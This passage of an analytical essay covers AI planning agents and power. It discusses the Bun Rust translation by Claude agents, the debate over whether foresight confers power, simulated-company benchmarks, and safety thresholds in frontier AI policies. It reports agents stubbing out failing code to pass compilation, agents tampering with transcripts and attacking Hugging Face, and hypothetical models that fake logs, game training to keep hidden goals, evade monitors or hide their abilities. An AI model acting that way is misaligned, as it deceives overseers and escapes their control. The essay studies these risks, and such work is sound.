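Branwen's prediction about demand has held up well. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, aiming to create virtual employees that could do practically any job. Developers now train their main models on long tasks and sell the same models for work that needs no planning, which is consistent with Carlsmith's argument about training methods.

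But some of the largest jobs that agents do look more like Drexler's services. Bun, a program for running and testing JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash.

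Sumner decided to translate everything at once and change as little as possible. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to about 64 agents working at once. Typically, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning. After the agents had translated the files, further workflows dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors and then with failing tests.

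No single agent had to plan the whole translation. Each worked on something like a file, a group of errors or a failing test, while Sumner decided which workflow came next. But the agents were all copies of one general model with different instructions, so they could have done far more than their tasks required. Early on, some ran commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work, until Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. If a service is a general model with a narrow assignment, its safety depends on how well the harness enforces that assignment.

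Narrow assignments can go wrong too. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and within a few hours the problem stopped. The review process was also weaker because the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the bugs independently, only 4% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 20% do.

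Sumner supervised the process closely but could not have checked every line. The translation added just over a million lines, and spending one second on each would have taken 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He monitored the agents' output, changed the instructions when something went wrong, checked whether the reviewers were catching real problems, and read a lot of the code alongside the original. This supports Drexler's view that people can oversee fast work without approving each step.

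All of Bun's tests passed before Sumner merged the new version. He says 19 new faults have been found since then, and his team has fixed them all. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it. Sumner's employer sells the model, so we should be cautious about that comparison. Outsiders can confirm that the new version is in use, though. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

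The job suited this approach unusually well because the old program specified what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests that worked with either language and made more than a million checks. Winning a client has no such specification. Even if the work is divided among bounded agents, a person or another AI system still has to decide what to try next as the client responds.

Scientist AI is at a much earlier stage. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero began with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading models. He said it was important for a system that monitors agents to be at least as smart as they are. The July 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting the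 training data but doesn't supply a complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team is proposing experiments to test its assumptions.

LawZero is also researching how to build agents on top of the predictor, which suggests that Branwen was right about the demand for them. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, a CBS News interview after the Hugging Face attack, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted toward goals it could reach sooner. It now aims to show that a different training method can avoid producing systems that prefer to cheat and hide it. Nobody has shown that a non-agentic system can compete with the best agents, though developers have spent much less on trying to build one than on building agents.

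## How much power better planning brings

The danger from planning agents depends partly on how much an agent gains by looking further ahead than the people around it. The power-seeking theorems don't address this, because they concern how useful options are to an agent, not how good it is at getting them. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the gain would be fairly small.

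They call a goal *short-term* if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with designing a bridge, writing a program to a specification or picking stocks for next week. A *long-term* goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. A system with short-term goals may still act on its own, for instance by driving a car, so the category is wider than tool AI.

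Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that powerful AI systems with long-term goals will exist. But they think humanity would lose control only if, in several key domains, no other kind of AI system was powerful. Otherwise, people opposing a system with long-term goals could use systems with short-term goals to write secure software and look for intrusions. They therefore propose comparing two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

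### Whether foresight stops paying

Their central claim is that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to look. Complex weather models beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until they do no better than the seasonal average.

Suppose that when demand for a bakery's rye bread is above or below average, nine-tenths of the difference carries over to the following week, with random changes added. One forecaster knows this week's demand exactly and understands how demand changes from week to week. Another always predicts the average.

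| Weeks ahead | Share of the squared error that the better forecaster avoids |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.5% |

The better forecaster already knows everything there is to know about this week, so no amount of extra intelligence would improve the last row.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man. Doctors scored about 1.2 above it, though they earned only a third as much. If processing information were the key to running a company, we would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence. In the discussion under the essay, Paul Christiano pointed out that running a company also takes experience and abilities that such tests measure badly, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. Edelman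 agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the central claim. The bakery example works because demand keeps returning to its average. Money and technology accumulate instead, and humanity is nowhere near any limit on them. If one company's better decisions let it grow by 12% a year while a rival that starts at the same size grows by 10%, it will be 43% larger than the rival after 20 years and about two and a half times as large after 50.

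An early lead can last, but nobody has to see 20 years ahead to get one. A manager who picks the option with the most growth each year would do just as well. In replies collected in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak suggested that a fairly simple rule can capture the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise over the long run. He accepted that a company might give up profit for growth, but thought it would need to see measurable progress on something. Kosoy replied that processes in the world run at many different speeds, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what it should do now. For example, a drug company knows when its patents expire, even though it can't predict next month's sales exactly.

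Human chief executives also plan for distant events, such as the expiry of a patent. Long-term planning would give an AI system a special advantage only through strategies that pay off late, show no measurable progress along the way and are too complicated for its human rivals to find. Barak and Edelman have good reason to doubt that such strategies are common in a noisy world, but they haven't shown that none exist, and a single one might be enough to give an AI system that advantage.

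### What training on short tasks produces

The rest of Barak and Edelman's case is about how developers build AI systems. They suggest that people might extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Their example is the chess engine Stockfish, which borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, a program trained by reinforcement learning, and later beat programs of that kind. Christiano didn't find the example convincing, and Edelman conceded that extraction would probably be extremely hard.

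They also suggest that fixed laws may link a system's performance to its data and computing power, in which case the system couldn't improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code. Christiano agreed that there are limits but expected research to keep reducing the computing power needed. He guessed, conservatively, that doubling research effort might cut the computing power needed to a quarter.

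Distant rewards are also hard to learn from. If 5% of an agent's steps lead to a dead end and it gets a reward only at the finish, about 60% of its 10-step attempts will succeed, compared with 0.6% of its 100-step attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which is rarely possible in business. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives.

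The essay dates from a time when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers now use reinforcement learning on long software tasks, so the difficulty it describes has held them back less than it suggests. But a run of several hours is still short compared with a ten-year strategy. Growing time horizons don't change that, because METR points out that they don't measure how long a system can work independently. The essay's prediction about training has held up so far.

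The amount of power that better planning brings matters for safety only if short-term training produces short-term aims. Barak and Edelman argue that such training won't consistently produce a long-term goal unless the goal is linked to the training objective. A text predictor could write "blah" ten times, score poorly on those words, and then score very well because the next "blah" is easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training scored the prediction of each word separately, on text written by people.

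Christiano thought long-term aims could emerge anyway, in two ways. One begins with cheating on a short task. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent for how well its software seems to run in the first hour after release, and the agent learns to fake the logs. The company finds out a week later and trains the agent not to. The agent might learn never to fake logs, or it might learn only to avoid fakes that someone would notice within a week. In the second case, the company has unintentionally taught the agent to look a week ahead. Further corrections could teach it to look even further ahead.

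Selection could have the same effect. Suppose that out of 100 models, 95 pursue only the current task and cheat whenever they can, while five pursue long-term aims and behave well for now. If each round of checks removes 90% of the models that cheat, those with long-term aims make up 34% of the models left after one round and 84% after two.

Edelman objected that this could go far only if companies ignored the problem. Faked logs harm the company using the agent, so he compared the situation to employing a dishonest worker, which companies take expensive precautions to avoid. Christiano expected companies to notice, but he worried that retraining is the quickest way to make a common problem disappear and that competitors would be doing it too. He estimated a 40% chance of significant trouble from this, which he called a wild guess.

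MONA, a training method that rewards an overseer's approval instead of later outcomes, would remove some of the pressure toward longer-term aims. But David Lindner, who worked on it, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent could still seek approval by bad means within a single step. If the company later trained against bad behavior it had missed, the system's aims could still start to become longer-term.

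Christiano's other route starts with a model that acquires some long-term goal during training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to score well so that training doesn't change the goal. A great many long-term goals would lead to this behaviour, but very few short-term ones would produce equally good scores. Christiano gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple fixes wouldn't solve it. Edelman considered it plausible but speculative, and said it would defeat the essay's argument only if it happened almost every time, since people need only some powerful systems without such goals. Christiano answered that people might not be able to tell which systems those were.

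Both routes satisfy Barak and Edelman's condition, because in each a long-term goal accompanies high training scores. Their claim about training can therefore be true without being very reassuring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had short tasks, and some tampered with their transcripts, which resembles the start of Christiano's first route. Nobody has yet shown that correcting such behaviour makes a model's goals longer-term.

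### Access and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power depends more on access and institutions than on intelligence. Even an excellent plan for a new drug achieves nothing without a laboratory, money, patients and a regulator's approval. People are also slow to grant access where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the safety-related limits on speed in highly consequential tasks as "extremely strong" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*), and cite medical device regulation as an example.

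The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responds with an incident from the days before it started writing, when a very influential website released an untested update to its chatbot. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and caused havoc for hours. This doesn't refute the claim about dangerous and regulated work, since a website's chatbot isn't a medical device. But it shows how easily a company can give an AI system access to a huge audience when no regulator prevents it.

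AI systems can also gain more access until the people who grant it no longer decide much. The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan expects AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. In the Industrial Revolution, machines replaced muscle power and left people to work with their brains, and the post asks what people will do once machines replace brain power too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

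Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an intelligent system with no access has no power, which is a good reason to limit what agents can reach. It's a weaker reason to expect those limits to last, because companies gain by giving agents more access, and the agents at OpenAI reached systems that nobody had meant to open to them.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the best possible performance at both tasks.

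In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants. That October, the best human forecasters still led on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with an average squared error of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best language model. Those errors correspond to missing by about 28 and 32 percentage points. Both results predate the models of 2026, so they can't show the limit of AI forecasting.

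A much better AI forecaster wouldn't necessarily give AI planners an advantage over people. The human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's comparison could ask it the same questions as the AI planner. The planner would have an advantage only if acting well on the forecasts required more speed or more complicated reasoning than the human could manage.

Persuasion brings influence more directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Barak and Edelman had doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, because even a clever person struggles to talk a dog out of a bone. One reader of their essay replied that he could still do this much better than another dog could.

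The results count against that doubt but don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. They also fit Barak and Edelman's view that short-term systems will supply most of the power, because a conversation is short and the donation is easy to measure. But this makes the view less comforting, because a system that can win people over in one conversation could gain a lot of influence without planning beyond that conversation.

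### Running a simulated company

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language-model agents can manage a business over a long period. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had each of 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, three times, starting with $200,000 each time. The agent chooses contracts, assigns work to eight employees and pays their salaries, which grow over time. About a third of the clients secretly enlarge the job after the agent accepts it, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can see only the last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients cheated.

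Only three models consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 over $1 million. These models mostly avoided the dishonest clients and concentrated on one or two good ones. Contracts from a client that trusts the company take up to 50% less work, so early successes made later ones easier.

Some of the other models understood the problem but, like the agents in the changing city, didn't act on what they knew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting any of them.

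*YC-Bench* shows that some models can build up an advantage over hundreds of turns. It can't settle the argument between Kosoy and Barak about whether the real world rewards this, because its designers wrote the growing benefits of trust into the rules.

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) built a harder and noisier simulation, *CEO-BENCH*, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent pays for research, advertising and support immediately, but the revenue may arrive weeks later. It also has to infer from sales records and social media what customers want, while their preferences and the economy keep changing. The team tested 16 models three times each and compared them with a simple program that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use.

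| Manager | Final cash in the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models did worse than Qwen, and a program with a few fixed rules beat every model. However, the researchers found those rules by trying many versions in the simulation and keeping the best, while each model had only three attempts. The result shows that a simple strategy found by search can do well in the simulation, which is weaker support than it may seem for Barak and Edelman's view that simple strategies do well in a noisy world.

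There may also be far more to gain. Chen and colleagues estimate very loosely that a company could finish with up to $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the program made. Their estimate assumes the highest prices customers would accept, which a manager would have to discover. If even a tenth of that amount is attainable, foresight and information are worth much more in this simulation than any model has gained from them.

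Even when the team shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models it tested finished with more than its starting cash. The team attributes this to poor coordination over short periods as well as long ones, though 50 days may also be too little time to recover the cost of attracting the first customers.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned its $11.3 million by growing the business quickly and then letting it shrink, which was sensible because only final cash counted. By day 420 it had no customers. The argument about power is about advantages that last, but in real life this strategy would have left it with money and no company.

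### Rivals who respond

The simulated rival in *CEO-BENCH* follows a formula. It makes some scheduled improvements, and it also raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of any improvement the agent makes to its product. If the agent improves quality by 10 points, customers come to expect 2 to 5 points more. Removing the rival made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the rival can't notice that the agent is saving cash for a price war, hire away its staff, spread a rumour or complain to a regulator. The dishonest clients in *YC-Bench* are even simpler, because they keep using the same trick after an agent has seen through it.

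Real rivals could make long plans more or less valuable. They may ruin an elaborate plan by doing something unexpected, as Barak and Edelman would predict. But they also give a good planner more opportunities to gain an advantage by bluffing, making alliances or provoking mistakes. A simulation with scripted rivals leaves out both effects.

A better test would have several companies compete in one market with equal funds and the same underlying model. In some companies, an agent would set the strategy and carry it out. In others, people would set the strategy and give the model bounded jobs, such as forecasting demand or writing software. In a third group, agents would be in charge but told to judge every decision by its results within a month. If the agents without the one-month limit beat the human teams but not the agents with it, their advantage would come mostly from something other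 than foresight, such as speed. Researchers could then repeat the contest over a month, a year and five years. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that any advantage from foresight would level off or shrink as the contest got longer, while Kosoy's implies that it could keep growing.

One contest wouldn't settle the matter for long. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human players would add nothing. Barak and Edelman's argument relies on noise, which chess lacks, so the same thing may not happen in business. But it would be risky to assume that the human contribution will stay valuable just because it is valuable now.

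The contest would also overstate how well the human teams would do in practice if their AI tools always followed instructions. Kosoy argued that people may struggle to specify even a short-term goal such as preventing a break-in. For example, a proof that a program is secure doesn't help if the attacker exploits a flaw in the hardware. Christiano raised the worse possibility that the systems defending people might have the same faults as the system they were meant to stop, and join it. A realistic test would therefore include some tools that pursue their own scores even when this harms the team, and the team wouldn't know which ones they were.

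## Whether there is a threshold, and where to draw it

A contest between companies run by people and companies run by AI could take years, and governments and developers have to decide before it ends which systems need special care. They usually set a threshold, but the word has three meanings in this debate.

A threshold can mean a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. The evidence for one is weak. METR's time horizons have grown fast but without an obvious break, and a system that starts completing a long task may have improved at only one skill.

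A threshold can also mean a *change in the kind of danger*, such as the change from passive failures to active ones. This doesn't require a jump in ability. An agent that gets slightly better each month at finding ways around obstacles will eventually be able to get around the software that monitors it. Its overseers can then no longer rely on that software, even if the agent improved no more that month than in any other.

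Finally, a threshold can be a *line for rules*, a point that people choose for imposing extra precautions. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, but towns still have good reasons to set a speed limit there. Suppose a safety review of an AI agent costs €50,000 and halves the chance of a €10 million accident. If that chance is p without the review, the review saves this much on average:

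0.5 × p × €10 million = €5 million × p

The review is worth its cost when p, the risk of harm, is above 1%, so a company should start reviewing its agents at about that point, even if the risk rises smoothly from 0.1% to 5% as they improve. It should start earlier if it can't measure the risk well or couldn't undo the harm.

Carlsmith knows of no capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, so any line based on capability will probably miss some dangerous systems, catch some harmless ones, or both. Speed limits have the same problem, so this is no argument against having rules. How much it matters depends on what happens when a system crosses the line. If the only result is another round of tests, a false alarm does little harm. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban would need a more accurate line, because each false alarm would deprive people of a useful system, although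 they would reply that one missed system could be catastrophic.

### When people supply the planning

A threshold based on planning might be in the wrong place. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that is better than any human at breaking into computers and persuading people, but never plans beyond the task in front of it. Officials choose the targets, decide when to hide and when to attack, and work out how to respond when a victim notices. The AI system isn't an APS system, yet the agency might use it to take control of other countries' infrastructure and eventually their governments. Similarly, people spent years planning the attack in which Stuxnet, a program with no goals of its own, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

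One could object that the officials and the software together form a planner. Carlsmith's automated chief executive was also a planner made of parts that didn't plan individually, though here some of the parts are human. If the combination has all three properties Carlsmith describes, the example might seem to confirm his argument.

But the difference matters for prevention. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend, whereas the agency's software does what its users want, so making it more obedient would not help. Governments would have to control who can use it, with laws, access restrictions and international agreements. The agency may also be easier to detect than an autonomous system, because its officials have to communicate with one another and keep instructing the software. They can also direct only a limited number of copies at once.

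These are good reasons to use different safeguards. But if human planners are easier to detect and have limited attention, an AI system that plans for itself is more dangerous for both reasons. It also makes misuse easier. Sumner could supervise up to about 64 agents while they translated Bun because they could do each piece of work without him. Similarly, a group that once needed hundreds of skilled hackers might need only a few people if its agents can plan the individual break-ins.

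People who worry about misuse have also argued that models might become highly skilled well before they can plan, and that a threshold based on planning would therefore come too late. This was more plausible when models could do impressive things only in short bursts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could both break into computers and organise the work. But a model might still be dangerous in a field such as biology without being good at long tasks, so rules about planning can't replace rules about particular dangerous skills.

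### Losing influence without an opponent

Humanity might also lose power without any person or machine trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose some of the influence that this dependence gave them.

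Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems later do most of the work, only 5% of its revenue might come from taxes on wages, and most of the rest from taxes on a few AI companies. A general strike would cost the government little, but it would have to take very seriously any threat from those companies to leave. Each employer that replaced its workers might have done so only to keep up with its competitors.

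Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting for protective governments would be enough to protect citizens, because AI systems could also come to produce much of the news and culture that shape people's votes, and much of the advice that politicians receive. Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. The argument is mostly theoretical, and it is hard to test because each step may look like ordinary economic change.

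Planning still matters, since an AI system would probably need it to replace many managers or officials. But every system involved might follow its instructions without seeking power. Nearly all of humanity could then be disempowered, as in Carlsmith's fifth premise, without the power-seeking in his fourth. No test of a single model would detect this, so governments would have to monitor society instead, for example by tracking how much income people get from work and how many important decisions a person can still reverse.

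### What the current rules measure

The European Union's AI Act starts with *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties. Developers often estimate training compute as

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies this to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is about 4 × 10²⁵, so the model is over the line. The calculation would be the same if nobody ever used the model as an agent.

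Developers can show they meet their duties by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control, and lists long-horizon planning among the abilities to consider. But each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI set out its tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU code and a Californian law. A model in the lowest tier for loss of control can reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks, but it isn't as good as a human expert and deceives people only when heavily prompted. In the middle tier, a model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for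 long periods, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems improving themselves.

OpenAI's older and better-known policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two main levels of capability. A *High* capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a *Critical* one creates a "qualitatively new threat vector". Critical is therefore a policy threshold meant to track a change in the kind of danger. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

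These levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack over many steps without human direction, is only a "research category". OpenAI assessed it as part of a broader category called model autonomy until April 2025, when the company split that category up and decided that its account of how long-range autonomy could cause severe harm wasn't mature enough for formal levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi strongly disliked the decision. OpenAI's reason looks weaker since the Hugging Face attack, although the harm it caused was far below the company's definition of severe.

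Planning matters in one part of the cybersecurity category. A model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. It can also reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help, which might take less planning.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires the company to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's assessment was still preliminary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and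 independent organisations test the model before release.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored work requires, so crossing a threshold can be expensive even when development continues.

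OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Besides cutting off internet access during training, OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These precautions depend largely on what a model can access, so they would apply to a model with tools even if nobody had established how well it plans.

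Google has come closer to testing for the abilities in Carlsmith's argument. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described two levels of *instrumental reasoning*. A model reached the lower level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reached the higher level if Google couldn't rule this out even by monitoring the model's reasoning. Both levels were only illustrative, and Google attached no rules about acceptable risk to them.

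Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced them with a single level called *stealth and situational awareness*. Its definition is almost the same as that of the old lower level, but when a model reaches it, Google must now periodically assess the remaining risk, including from using the model inside the company, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. The new version has no separate level for models that can evade monitoring of their reasoning, which is a loss, because such models would need different safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the new version an improvement overall but points out that it still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

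Google also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic set similar thresholds in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The first was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The second was the ability to accelerate AI progress to about twice its average rate between 2018 and 2024.

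| Rule | What it measures | What crossing the line triggers | Is planning itself the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute, then risk tiers that each developer defines | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control | No, but developers should consider it |
| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | Carrying out a severe threat over many steps without human direction | No formal level; a model with High or Critical capability in another category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment | Nearly, but only as a subject for research |
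| OpenAI, loss of control | Skill at long tasks, awareness of its situation and ability to evade monitoring | No deployment unless safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable | Partly |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if needed | Partly |
| Google, AI research | Acceleration or automation of AI development | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | No |
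| Anthropic, AI research (2025 version) | Automation of a junior researcher's work, or a dramatic acceleration of progress | Tighter security, and at the lower level a case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No |

None of these rules draws the line at planning alone, for good reasons. A chess program plans well but is harmless, and a company can directly observe whether a model is speeding up its research. The research levels also test planning indirectly, because a model must combine many abilities over long tasks to automate a researcher's job. But they could miss a model that is excellent at running political campaigns and mediocre at machine learning.

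Google's test of stealth concerns the change in danger more directly, but a stealthy model might hide the ability that the test is meant to find. OpenAI allows for this in principle. If a model may be hiding some of its ability, the company must either find a way to reveal its full ability or assume a cautious upper limit.

### Limiting how long an agent works alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take without a person's involvement. He objects to relying on training compute alone because much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computation it does while working. Limiting that computation would be difficult because agents can save results for later use, share work or keep learning. He would keep training compute as one part of a wider set of rules.

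Osogami's proposal begins with a list of permitted actions. Developers would leave out anything inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and include only actions that are individually acceptable in normal circumstances, such as searching the web. He thinks a few of these in a row are probably safe too, but nobody can be sure about a sequence of thousands that an agent has optimised for some goal. Regulators would therefore allow an agent to take T actions in a row only once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, the agent would have to either stop or continue only under a person's supervision.

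Suppose the limit is 100 actions, and the bookshop agent has to correct the spelling in 5,000 book descriptions. If it saves each correction and then marks the description as finished, it takes 10,000 actions and has to stop about 100 times. At five minutes per stop, a person would spend more than eight hours supervising a harmless job.

Suppose the agent redirects the shop's income to the wrong bank account. It logs in to the payment provider, changes the account number and confirms the change. This takes three actions, so the limit doesn't stop it.

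| Rule | Correcting 5,000 descriptions | Redirecting the shop's income |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Treats both jobs alike, because the same model does them | Treats both jobs alike |
| Limit of 100 actions | Stops the agent about 100 times | Allows it |
| Human approval for changes to bank details | Allows it | Stops the agent before the change |

Osogami answers each problem. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, so if the agent corrected a private copy and published all the descriptions together, the whole job might count as one action. Developers could leave changes to bank details off the list of permitted actions. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the result depend mostly on how the developer defines an action and what it puts on the list. Osogami proposes that developers make both choices and submit them to a regulator, who would have to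 check them carefully.

The comparison is also a little unfair, because his proposal is meant to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, not misdirected payments. He accepts that length is "not a direct proxy for risk" and claims only that the number of dangerous sequences grows as longer ones become possible. It's hard to think of a three-step route to human extinction without an action that any sensible developer would forbid. He would also set different limits for agents that can control physical equipment.

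There is some evidence that the length of a run matters. A half-hour test would have missed how OpenAI's long-running model got past its restrictions. A regulator that required good evidence from shorter runs before allowing longer ones might have caught the problem at a safer stage.

But regulators could not check every shorter sequence. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, sequences of length 10, and each additional step multiplies the number by 20. Regulators would have to rely on a sample, and an agent that recognised the tests might behave well in all of them.

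Agents that work together raise another difficulty. If 700 agents each take 100 actions, they take 70,000 in total without any of them exceeding its own limit. Osogami would add up the actions of cooperating agents, which requires someone to know that they are cooperating. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were cooperating when they attacked Hugging Face. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate implicitly, by chance.

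The number of actions may therefore work better as a trigger for more testing and monitoring than as a strict limit. The bookshop agent could correct a private copy of the descriptions all day while software monitored its work, but it would need a person's approval to publish them or change bank details. If the owner later wanted it to run the shop alone for a week, the developer would first have to test it in week-long runs. A model that had shown it could evade the monitor would be ruled out, even if it needed only a few actions to do the work.
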